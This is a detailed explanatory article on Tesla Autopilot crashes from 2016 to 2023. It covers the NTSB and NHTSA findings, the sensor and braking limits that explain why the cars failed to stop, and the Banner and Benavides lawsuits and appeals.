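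He also had less time than the Williston driver. Land Line's *NTSB*, a trucking magazine's summary of the preliminary findings, describes video from the car and a surveillance camera of the truck slowing down while across the lanes. At 11 mph, a truck of ordinary length would have entered Banner's lane about three seconds before the impact, when he was about 300 feet away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 0.7 g, he would have needed about 380 feet to stop from 69 mph, so he would still have hit the trailer at around 40 mph. From the 55 mph speed limit, he would have needed about 265 feet and could have stopped. These figures are rough, and an attentive driver might have slowed earlier on seeing a truck approach a stop sign too fast. But most trucks do stop, and neither a person nor a computer can brake for every truck that approaches a stop sign.

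The car itself did not react to the truck. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the Model 3's forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds. It also said that Autopilot's vision system had failed to "consistently detect and track the truck" as it crossed. "Consistently" suggests that the software detected the trailer in some camera frames and lost it in others. Driving software generally waits until it has detected an object over several frames before braking, because flickering detections are often false, so it may not brake for an object it detects only intermittently.

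This was a more modest description than Tesla had given in 2016, when it said its cars could brake for anything that interrupted the flat surface of the road ahead. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) gives another reason from Tesla's analysis, that Autopilot was intended for limited-access highways, which have no crossing traffic. US 441 has about 34 intersections and private driveways along the five-mile stretch where Banner crashed.

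### A warning at Warrenton

In July 2023 a 2023 Model Y on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer that was pulling out of a truck stop onto US 29 in Fauquier County, Virginia, south of Warrenton. The Tesla's driver, a 57-year-old man, died. The road has four lanes and a median, and traffic joins it from intersections and driveways. The county sheriff's office obtained a search warrant for the car's event data recorder, and Krisher (2023) reported some of the results in *Virginia sheriff's office says Tesla was running on Autopilot*.

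The car had been traveling at 70 mph in a 45 mph zone. The sheriff's spokesman said that the recorder data "indicated that the system was aware of something in the roadway", and that the car had warned the driver to take control, which the cars at Williston and Delray Beach had not done. The brakes came on one second before the impact and slowed the car a little, but the spokesman could not say whether the driver or the car had applied them. He also did not say how early the warning came, so it is hard to judge how useful it was. Five seconds would have given the driver a real chance, but in a second and a half most people could have done little more than touch the pedal.

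The sheriff's office concluded that at the speed limit the driver would have had more than enough time to stop. On the assumptions used for Delray Beach, a car needs about 390 feet to stop from 70 mph and about 200 feet from 45 mph. A speeding driver also loses the right of way under Virginia law. Prosecutors dropped a reckless driving charge against the truck driver at the sheriff's request.

NHTSA inspected the car and the site. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the summary of its main Autopilot investigation, the agency judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid the crash, and it attached no condition about the speed limit. It gave Warrenton as one of two examples of a pattern it had found in many frontal crashes, and noted that drivers reacted late or not at all "across all Tesla hardware versions".

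### What the newer hardware rules out

Between Williston and Warrenton, Tesla had replaced nearly every part of the system that might have been at fault.

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 | Warrenton, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 | 2023 Model Y |
| Sensors facing ahead | One camera and radar | Several cameras and radar | Cameras only |
| Computer | Mobileye EyeQ3 chip | Nvidia | Tesla's own |
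| Vision software | Mobileye's | Tesla's | Tesla's |
| Road | Divided, with side roads | Divided, with driveways and side roads | Divided, with driveways and side roads |
| Truck | Turning left across the car's lanes from the median | Turning left out of a driveway | Pulling out of a truck stop |
| Car's speed and the limit | 74 mph in a 65 zone | 69 mph in a 55 zone | 70 mph in a 45 zone |
| Time on Autopilot | 37 of the last 41 minutes | About 10 seconds | Not published |
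| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes | None detected in the last 7.7 seconds | Not published |
| Car's response | None | None | A warning, and perhaps late braking |

Several explanations for the Williston crash cannot account for one or both of the later crashes. Mobileye trained its software on images of vehicles from behind, which may explain why the Williston car did not recognize the side of a trailer, but the Delray Beach car did not use that software. Tesla's first explanation, a white trailer against a bright sky, does not fit the Delray Beach crash, which happened before sunrise. Radar that mistook the trailer for an overhead sign, or a rule that camera and radar must both detect an object before the car brakes, could still have contributed to the Delray Beach crash, but not to the Warrenton crash, because that car had no radar.

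Long stretches of passive supervision don't explain the Delray Beach crash either, so the delay before the first hands-on-wheel warning can't be the only problem with driver monitoring.

The crashes still have similarities, mostly in how Autopilot was designed and used. All three drivers used it on roads with crossing traffic, which Tesla had told them not to do, but the software did not prevent it. All were speeding, and none reacted in time. In at least the first two cars, Tesla had not designed the emergency braking to handle crossing vehicles.

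Perception did improve. The car at Williston recorded no sign of the truck, the one at Delray Beach detected it unreliably, and the one at Warrenton apparently detected something and issued a warning. If the sheriff's account is right, the Warrenton car detected an obstacle, but its confidence in the detection rose too late or its threshold for hard braking was too high. This reading would fit the trade-off in setting a braking threshold, but it is tentative, because NHTSA did not mention the warning in its summary and a recorder shows less about what the software perceived than Tesla's own logs would.

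### Who decides where Autopilot runs

All three drivers would have been steering for themselves if Autosteer had worked only on roads with ramps. The NTSB had asked for such a restriction after Williston, and after Delray Beach it named Tesla's failure to impose one as a contributing factor. Tesla maintained that drivers should choose where to use Autosteer.

The NTSB argued that Level 2 systems need restrictions on where they run more than advanced automation does, because they have more limitations. People are poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and many drivers don't fully understand what their car can't detect, so a warning in the manual is weak protection. The board quoted the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, which wanted these systems to enforce their own limits "rather than relying on users to do so". The board also held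 that such a restriction was technically feasible, since Tesla's cars could already identify the type of road they were on.

The other five manufacturers that received the recommendation sent replies the board found acceptable. Tesla had still not replied in February 2020, when the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, complained that 881 days had passed. A year later, in the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), he wrote that Tesla had since told the board that "ODD [operational design domain] limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Sumwalt answered that SAE's standard treats the domain of a Level 2 system as limited.

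Tesla made its case at greater length in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), a reply to a Washington Post article. The company wrote that drivers of Level 2 cars are in control at all times, are told so and agree to it, and can switch the system off whenever they like. It said its data strongly indicated that customers were safer for "having the choice to decide when it is appropriate to engage Autopilot features", and that the features, properly used, improved safety "on all road classes". In the last quarter of 2022, it recorded one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.40 million miles in Teslas without it. If Autopilot prevents crashes, withholding it leads to more deaths, and Tesla called it "morally indefensible" not to make such systems more widely available.

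Tesla blamed misuse for the crashes in the article. It said that in one Florida case Autopilot had restricted the car to 45 mph because of the type of road, but the driver held down the accelerator to keep going at 60 mph and ran a stop sign. He later testified that he knew driving safely was his responsibility.

Tesla's argument has merit, because lane-keeping probably prevents some crashes on ordinary highways, such as those in which a tired driver drifts off the road. A restriction would give up that benefit to prevent crashes like Banner's. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how often Teslas crash on roads with cross traffic, with and without Autopilot. Tesla's figures don't show this, because they combine all roads, and drivers use Autopilot heavily on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile even without it.

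The claim about "all road classes" is also hard to reconcile with Tesla's instructions. Before a driver could use Autosteer for the first time, the Model 3 displayed a message saying that Autosteer was designed for highways with a center divider and no cross traffic. Tesla wrote in its 2023 recall report that Autosteer was for controlled-access highways, unless it was working with the separate feature for city streets. Under those instructions, using Autosteer on US 441 was not proper use. Tesla had defined an operational design domain but left drivers responsible for staying within it. Its example of the speeding driver can also be used against it, because the car identified the road as unsuitable and lowered the speed but did not switch Autosteer off.

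NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no plans to develop a way to verify that Level 2 systems operate only in the conditions they were designed for. It said it would use its enforcement powers if it found incidents "in which a system did not perform as designed". That standard would not cover a crash like Delray Beach, where, by Tesla's account, the emergency braking worked as designed. Sumwalt called the approach misguided because it waited for problems to occur. The NTSB took the unusual step of naming NHTSA's inaction as a contributing factor in Banner's death. NHTSA responded that every vehicle on sale requires a human driver to stay in control.

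In October 2021 the NTSB's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. She objected that Tesla had begun letting drivers request FSD Beta before addressing "the very design shortcomings" behind the earlier deaths (Insurance Journal, 2021). Musk had not replied by December 2023. The recall that month did not confine Autosteer to controlled-access highways.

Restricting partial automation to freeways avoids crossing trailers but not stopped vehicles. Ford's BlueCruise works only on highways that Ford has mapped and approved, and in March 2026 the NTSB reported that overreliance on it had contributed to two fatal crashes. The board again asked for federal performance standards for partial automation.

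### The Banner lawsuit

Banner's widow, Kim Banner, sued Tesla on behalf of his estate, claiming negligence and strict liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The estate alleged that the Model 3 lacked effective automatic emergency braking, although cheaper cars from other makers had offered it since the 2015 model year. NHTSA had found no sign that those systems were meant for crossing traffic either, which weakens the comparison. The estate also listed eight similar incidents involving Autopilot. Its expert witness, Mary Cummings, testified that Tesla had caused the death in as many as twenty ways.

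Tesla portrayed Banner as someone who understood what he had bought. He worked with software, repaired his own cars, and had declined the "Full Self Driving Capability" option. The manual included a warning that TACC was not a collision avoidance system and could not detect every object, especially above 50 mph. Each time he engaged Autosteer, the display showed an instruction to keep his hands on the wheel.

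On November 17, 2023, Judge Reid Scott refused to dismiss the case, the Associated Press (2023) reported. He also allowed the estate to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. He found the crash "eerily similar" to Williston and thought it reasonable to conclude that Tesla was "acutely aware" that Autopilot failed to detect cross traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). He faulted Tesla for leaving the technology unchanged, for inadequate warnings and for misleading advertising, including a 2016 video that showed a Tesla driving itself but did not indicate that customers could not buy that ability. He also faulted the company for not confining Autopilot to limited-access highways and for monitoring drivers by steering-wheel torque instead of a camera.

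A Florida appeals court reversed the decision on punitive damages on February 26, 2025. The opinion, *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025), required the estate to show a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to criminal manslaughter, a higher standard than gross negligence. The court found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver-assistance features were likely to cause death or serious injury. It described those features as state of the art and compliant with all industry and regulatory standards. It also said that Tesla had warned drivers repeatedly and could not be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist.

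The last point answers the complaint that Autopilot could not detect crossing trucks, but not the complaints about road limits and driver monitoring, which the court did not discuss separately. In 2019, Cadillac was already selling cars with a driver-facing camera, and Tesla's own cars could identify road types. Compliance with regulations also proves little, because no performance standards exist for partial automation or driver monitoring, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

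After the ruling, the estate could still seek ordinary damages for negligence and a defective product, but the case never reached a jury. According to Claims Journal (2025), a July 7, 2025 court filing disclosed a confidential settlement about a week before Tesla went on trial in Miami over another fatal crash from 2019.

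## Culver City, 2018, and other crashes into stationary objects

At about 8:40 a.m. on January 22, 2018, a 2014 Model S on Autopilot drove into the back of a fire truck on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. The fire truck was empty, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries. Interstate 405 is a freeway with ramps, a concrete median barrier and no crossing traffic. Tesla considered it a suitable road for Autopilot, so the road restrictions that might have prevented the deaths at Williston and Delray Beach would not have prevented this crash.

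Emergency crews had responded to a collision on the northbound side. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a Highway Patrol car was parked on the left shoulder of the southbound side, and the fire truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane next to it. Both had their emergency lights on. The Tesla was following a large SUV or pickup in that lane in heavy traffic. When that vehicle moved right to go around the fire truck, the Tesla stayed in the lane and sped up.

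### The last fifteen seconds

The car sent its data to Tesla wirelessly, and Tesla gave them to the NTSB.

| Time before impact | Tesla's speed | Vehicle ahead in the lane | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | Rises from 9 to 18 mph | 30 to 46 ft away | The Tesla follows a first vehicle |
| 7 to 4 s | Steady at 21 mph | Gap shrinks from 148 to 108 ft | The Tesla follows a second vehicle, which is slowing |
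| 4 to 3 s | About 21 mph | Leaves the lane | The second vehicle moves right, exposing the fire truck |
| 3 to 0.5 s | Rising | None | TACC accelerates toward its set speed |
| 0.49 s | Still rising | None | The car detects a stationary object and warns the driver |
| 0 s | 30.9 mph | None | Impact, with no braking or steering by the driver and no automatic emergency braking |

When the slow vehicle ahead moved out of the way, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) detected nothing in front of the car and accelerated toward its set speed, as it normally does. That speed was 80 mph, although the driver told investigators he had chosen 65. The car sped up from 21 to 31 mph, which more than doubled the energy of the impact.

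The Tesla averaged about 26 mph over the last three seconds before the crash and covered about 115 feet, so it was roughly 115 to 145 feet from the fire truck when the vehicle ahead moved over. At 21 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.7 g needs less than 70 feet to stop. TACC could have stopped the car from that speed in about 30 feet at 0.5 g, the limit the NTSB gave for the 2015 Model S. Either the driver or TACC therefore had enough room to stop, even after the lane change.

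An attentive driver would also have had an earlier clue. The gap closed by 40 feet in three seconds, so the vehicle ahead must have slowed to around 12 mph while the Tesla held 21. The gap was still more than three seconds long, which is probably why TACC didn't brake, but a person might have wondered why the vehicle ahead was slowing so much.

The warning came when the Tesla was about 22 feet from the truck, too late for anyone to react. Full automatic emergency braking at that instant would have roughly halved the impact speed but not prevented the crash.

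### Coffee, a bagel and 78 seconds of steering torque

The driver was a 47-year-old man commuting from Woodland Hills to Los Angeles. After the crash, he told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. He later told the NTSB that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with a hand on his knee touching the wheel. Fortune (2019) reported that he said he was looking forward but could not see the fire truck in time. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or similar device. His phone records showed no calls or texts in the last minutes before the crash, but such records don't show app use.

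Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the 66-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of those 29 minutes. During the final stretch on Autopilot, which lasted almost 14 minutes, the car displayed the message to hold the wheel four times and sounded one chime. It detected no torque on the wheel in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds but gave no hands-on-wheel warning, because the Tesla had dropped below 25 mph, and the software then waited ten minutes at such speeds before warning the driver. Tesla had cut that wait to two minutes by the time the NTSB published its findings in September 2019. With the shorter wait, the driver would have received a message more than a minute and a half before the crash, though he could have cleared it by touching the wheel.

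The driver had owned the car for about six months and had not read the manual. He most liked to use Autopilot in the carpool lane, because other cars seldom change lanes there. He called the system reliable but thought its name was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself. His case is therefore weak evidence that the name misleads drivers, and better evidence that a person can know the car does not fully drive itself and still stop watching the road.

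The NTSB's probable cause began with the driver's failure to respond to the fire truck, which the board attributed to inattention and overreliance on the system. It also included his use of Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's guidance, and Autopilot's design, which "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task". After the Williston crash, the board had called the design only a contributing factor. The board discussed the car's late detection of the truck but, as with Williston, did not include it in the probable cause.

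### Why radar discounts a parked truck

A car's radar transmits a radio signal and measures the delay of the echo, which gives the distance to whatever reflected the signal. If that distance is changing, the echo also comes back at a slightly different frequency. This Doppler shift gives the closing speed, which a radar can measure very accurately. Direction is harder to measure because a small antenna produces a wide beam.

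The software knows how fast the car itself is going, so it can work out how fast an object straight ahead is moving over the ground:

object's speed = car's speed − closing speed

Subtracting the closing speed from the car's own speed gives an object's speed along the car's path. For a car at 65 mph, a vehicle ahead with a closing speed of 5 mph is doing 60 and is almost certainly traffic. A parked fire truck has a closing speed of 65 mph, so its calculated speed is zero. The result is also zero for an overhead sign, a bridge, a guardrail or a metal plate in the road, and would be for the crossing trailer at Williston.

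Position does not easily separate a stopped vehicle from a sign or bridge either. At 400 feet, an error of 3 degrees in direction shifts an object's measured position 21 feet sideways, nearly the width of two freeway lanes. A bridge 16 feet above the road is only about 2 degrees higher than the road surface at that distance, and many car radars of the period could barely measure height. Closing speed is little help, because a sign 400 feet ahead and 20 feet to the side closes less than a tenth of a mile per hour more slowly than an object dead ahead.

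Engineers dealt with this by filtering on motion. The tracking software, which links radar echoes over time and groups those from the same object, commonly kept anything it had detected moving and discounted everything else. The system keeps tracking a car that brakes to a halt ahead because the radar detected it while it was still moving. Adaptive cruise control can therefore work well in stop-and-go traffic, but it may still drive the car toward a vehicle that was already stationary when it came into range.

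The rule is less reckless than it looks because it prevents many false positives. On a freeway with two overhead structures per mile, a car at 65 mph passes under one about every 28 seconds, and braking for even a small share of them would make the system unusable.

A camera can keep the system from ignoring a parked truck by recognizing it as a vehicle in the lane. This probably explains why the 2015 Model S that NHTSA tested usually stopped for a stationary dummy car. The dummy looked like the rear of an ordinary car, and the track was otherwise empty. The fire truck in Culver City had an unusual shape and stood at an angle. Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual shapes can delay or prevent classification, and that AEB needed the radar and the camera to agree.

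Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had described a more capable system in September 2016, when he said that the radar would detect "anything large, or metallic, or anything that's dense" and start braking, even if the vision system did not recognize the object. He expected this to work better with Autopilot on, because the system would then have the car's path, and thought the car would most likely brake to a complete stop. The fire truck in Culver City fit his description, Autopilot was on, and the car's software dated from December 2017, more than a year after his remarks.

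The NTSB did not trace the failure to a particular sensor. It had no camera data from the crash, and its brief describes detecting stationary objects only as a general challenge for manufacturers. The radar filter is probably part of the explanation, but the record does not show whether the radar discounted the truck, the camera failed to classify it, or both.

### When the vehicle ahead moves out of the way

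Engineers call the Culver City sequence a cut-out scenario, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and exposes something stationary. Until then, the lead vehicle blocks the camera's view and gives TACC a moving target to follow. The software then has to detect the new object, classify it and decide to brake in the time left.

At 65 mph a car covers 95 feet per second. In the table below, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, brakes at 0.7 g, and needs 345 feet to stop. TACC takes half a second to confirm the obstacle, brakes at 0.5 g, and needs 330 feet. The TACC figures apply only if it recognizes the truck.

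| Situation at 65 mph | Distance to the truck when it appears | Time left | Attentive driver | TACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vehicle ahead, truck visible from afar | 1,000 ft | 10.5 s | Stops easily | Stops easily |
| Lead vehicle 2 s ahead, leaves 2 s before the truck | 381 ft | 4 s | Stops | Stops |
| Lead vehicle 2 s ahead, leaves 1 s before the truck | 286 ft | 3 s | Hits at 35 mph | Hits at 26 mph |
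| Lead vehicle 1 s ahead, leaves 1 s before the truck | 191 ft | 2 s | Hits at 57 mph | Hits at 46 mph |

On an open road, the software could take seven seconds to confirm an obstacle and still stop the car. When a lead vehicle leaves the lane late, every tenth of a second of delay raises the impact speed, and requiring matching detections from two sensors slows confirmation. Drivers, unlike TACC, may see flashing lights over the roof of the vehicle ahead, keep a longer gap, or follow that vehicle into the next lane. But the last two rows show that watching the road is not always enough if the gap is short.

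Tesla's manual warned owners that TACC "cannot detect all objects and may not brake/decelerate for stationary vehicles", and that the risk was greatest above 50 mph when a vehicle ahead moves out of the way. The Culver City crash closely matched this warning except for the speed. The Tesla was going only 21 mph when the fire truck came into view, so there was time to brake. TACC accelerated instead because it treated the absence of a detected vehicle as a clear road. A rule that held the speed for a second or two after a lead vehicle slowed and swerved would have given the software more time, but it would also have made the car feel sluggish in traffic.

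NHTSA's standard tests did not include a cut-out. Euro NCAP, a European organization that rates new cars for safety, tested the scenario in 2018 in a preliminary evaluation of ten models from ten manufacturers, including the Model S. The NTSB reported that several models performed poorly when approaching a stationary vehicle even without a cut-out, so Tesla was not the only manufacturer with this weakness. Teslas on Autopilot hit a series of other emergency vehicles over the next four years.

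### Mountain View: a barrier instead of a vehicle

On March 23, 2018, two months after Culver City, a 2017 Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The crash killed the driver, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer. Autosteer took the car out of its lane at a left exit from US 101 and into the paved wedge between the exit and the through lanes, which ends at a concrete barrier. Once the Model X was no longer following another vehicle, TACC accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph, toward a set speed of 75. The car gave no collision warning, and neither AEB nor Huang braked. A collapsible cushion in front of the barrier should have absorbed much of the impact, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier, and the state had not repaired it.

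The NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered into the wedge because of the system's limitations, and that Huang did not respond because he was probably playing a game on his phone. It also found that Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance systems to detect crash cushions. A classifier that looks for vehicles would not be expected to identify one, and radar measures the same zero ground speed for it as for a guardrail. The systems could therefore miss stationary objects other than parked vehicles. In Culver City the car followed the correct lane, but in Mountain View one part of Autopilot steered toward a stationary object that another part could not detect.

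### Key Largo: through a T-junction

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road with no median. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash, mostly from facts that both sides accepted. TACC limited the car to 45 mph because of the type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran the stop sign at a T-junction and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the SUV into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

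McGee said that a driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. At 62 mph, a driver with the reaction time and braking used in the table needs about 320 feet to stop.

Unlike the car in Culver City, this one detected the parked Tahoe before hitting it. It also detected a pedestrian, the stop sign, the line painted at the junction and the edge of the road. It gave no collision warning and did not brake, although both functions could work at up to 90 mph. Autopilot displayed a visual alert and shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, for no recorded reason. The only earlier alert in the last 66 seconds or so was a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator.

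In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said the detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for developing future features and was not connected to the brakes or steering. In 2019, automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning were designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane. The Tahoe was side-on and off the road, so the software classed it as out of lane, even though the car was heading straight for it. Tesla said braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false stops.

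If Tesla is right about shadow mode, better cameras would not have changed the outcome at Key Largo, because the engineers had decided that this type of detection was not yet reliable enough to act on. That decision may have been correct for hard braking, but it is harder to defend for a chime. A false chime rarely causes a crash, though drivers who hear too many learn to ignore them. The manual said the collision warning had a range of up to 525 feet, which a car travels in almost six seconds at 62 mph. A chime at even two-thirds of that distance might have made McGee look up and stop.

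McGee's record also bears on the strike-out rule, which NHTSA had cited in 2017 when it accepted that Tesla had dealt with inattentive drivers. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 strikeouts, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. He is one driver, and perhaps an extreme one, but the penalty did not change his behavior, and Tesla had data showing this.

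### Benavides v. Tesla: each side's case

Benavides's family and Angulo settled their suit against McGee, then took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami in July 2025. The jury considered claims of defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs argued that the Model S should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane.

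They also argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the car too much. McGee testified that he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla had stated in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Musk had said that driver monitoring does little good once a system is much more reliable than a person, a remark the court dated to days before the crash. These statements are only weakly linked to McGee, since no evidence showed that he had seen the video or heard Musk, and he didn't think Musk's claims had affected his purchase. He also accepted that driving safely was his responsibility and that the car would not stop at signs. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself, which suggests that outright confusion was uncommon, although 7 percent of a large fleet is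 still a lot of drivers.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding in the dark and looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. It said that "no other car in existence would have stopped" under those conditions, that its tests of the most advanced 2019 cars supported this, and that the plaintiffs never named a car that could have done better. Under Florida law, a design is judged by the state of the art when the product was made. By Tesla's count, more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, but only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it to particular roads, and only four cars used a camera to monitor the driver.

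That answer is strong on emergency braking, where the plaintiffs' own expert, Alan Moore, had not concluded that the brakes should have come on. It is weaker on the other two alleged defects because, as in the Banner case, driver-facing cameras were already on sale and Tesla's software could identify unsuitable roads. Tesla replied that the Cadillac had a hands-free system, which needed restrictions that a hands-on system did not.

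Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, and offered this as proof that he was in control. It can equally illustrate the NTSB's complaint about steering-wheel torque, because McGee satisfied the sensor while looking at the floor.

Causation was the most difficult point for the plaintiffs to prove. McGee could have dropped his phone in any car, and the court recorded that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign and crash. Mary Cummings, who testified for the plaintiffs as she had for Banner's estate, conceded that it would be speculative to claim he would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. But she thought the stricter rules in Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have suspended him from using Autopilot before the crash. A driver who has to steer has more reason to leave a phone on the floor, but that doesn't prove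 McGee would have done so.

### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla owes only its share of the compensatory damages but all of the punitive damages.

| | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages, Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
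| Compensatory damages, Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Sum | $329 million | About $243 million |

Before the trial, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

Four weeks after the verdict, Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn it, order a new trial or reduce the award. Tesla repeated its case on the design and the driver, and argued that the jury should not have heard about Musk's predictions, other Autopilot crashes or the company's handling of the crash data. It called the data evidence a sideshow and noted that Bloom had already rejected a claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But that October she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An independent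 researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

Bloom upheld the verdict in a ruling made public on February 20, 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia.

The punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Tesla argues that a federal court applying Florida law must follow the state appeals court that ruled out punitive damages in the Banner case, because the evidence was materially the same. But the crashes differ in ways that matter to this argument. Banner had Autopilot on for ten seconds before he died, while Tesla had repeatedly recorded McGee's misuse. It is still an open question whether that amounts to the reckless disregard for life that Florida requires.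 The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

Even if punitive damages stand, the court may reduce them. Florida caps them at three times compensatory damages, so the limit depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million share is about $128 million, which would bring the total down to about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, and the punitive award is already below that. Tesla and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who filed a brief on its side in July, want the court to use the smaller figure. Tesla also contends that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to its share of the compensatory damages.

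Business groups have backed Tesla on liability too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes a manufacturer for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and that companies will leave such features out in response. The argument has some force for AEB, which acts only when the driver has failed to, but it fits Autosteer less well because the plaintiffs' complaint was that Autosteer made it easier for McGee to stop watching the road. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with no update since it filed its brief on July 9.

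## The run of crashes at emergency scenes, 2018 to 2022

After Culver City, Teslas kept hitting vehicles stopped on or beside highways for traffic stops or earlier crashes. By August 2021 NHTSA knew of eleven such crashes, including the one in Culver City. They had injured seventeen people and killed one. On August 13 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, covering an estimated 765,000 cars. *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles* (Krisher, 2021) described that as almost everything Tesla had sold in the United States since the start of the 2014 model year.

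Most of the crashes happened after dark, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), the notice that opened the investigation. The scenes were marked with emergency vehicle lights, flares, road cones and an illuminated arrow board to warn approaching drivers. NHTSA confirmed that all the Teslas had either Autopilot or TACC on during the approach.

### Eleven crashes, then sixteen

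In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Its list had grown to 16 crashes, with 15 injuries and one death, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). The agency had added six crashes and dropped one in Laguna Beach, California, because the police vehicle in that crash was parked out of traffic with its lights off. It did not explain why the injury count fell as the list grew.

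The table gives NHTSA's dates and places. Most of the descriptions come from a lawsuit by five police officers hurt in one of the crashes. *Plaintiffs' Original Petition* (Fields, Duenas and colleagues, 2021) lists other Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes to argue that Tesla knew of the problem. A crash attenuator truck carries a large cushion on its back, and road crews park it behind a work area to absorb the impact of a car that fails to stop.

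| Date | Place | What the Tesla hit | On NHTSA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Culver City, California | Fire truck | From 2021 |
| May 2018 | Laguna Beach, California | Parked police vehicle, lights off | Dropped in 2022 |
| December 2019 | Norwalk, Connecticut | Police car helping a disabled vehicle | From 2021 |
| December 2019 | Cloverdale, Indiana | Fire truck; a person in the Tesla died | From 2021 |
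| January 2020 | West Bridgewater, Massachusetts | State police car and the car it had stopped | From 2021 |
| July 2020 | Cochise County, Arizona | Patrol car at an earlier crash | From 2021 |
| August 2020 | Charlotte, North Carolina | Police car | From 2021 |
| November 2020 | Houston, Texas | Police vehicle | Added by 2022 |
| January 2021 | Mount Pleasant, South Carolina | Crash attenuator truck | Added by 2022 |
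| February 2021 | Montgomery County, Texas | Police SUVs at a traffic stop | From 2021 |
| March 2021 | Lansing, Michigan | Police car | From 2021 |
| April 2021 | Belmont, California | Emergency vehicle | Added by 2022 |
| May 2021 | Miami, Florida | Vehicle at an emergency scene | From 2021 |
| July 2021 | San Diego, California | Vehicle at an emergency scene | From 2021 |
| August 2021 | Orlando, Florida | Highway patrol car helping a stalled vehicle | Added by 2022 |
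| September 2021 | Petaluma, California | Emergency or crash attenuator truck | Added by 2022 |
| January 2022 | Desert Center, California | Emergency or crash attenuator truck | Added by 2022 |

All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the roads Tesla had designed Autopilot for, so restricting Autosteer to those roads would not have prevented any of them.

The list shows that the Culver City crash was not an isolated event, and it gave investigators a set of similar crashes with video and data logs. It does not show that Autopilot hits emergency vehicles more often than people do, because drivers without automation hit them too and NHTSA gave no mileage for either group.

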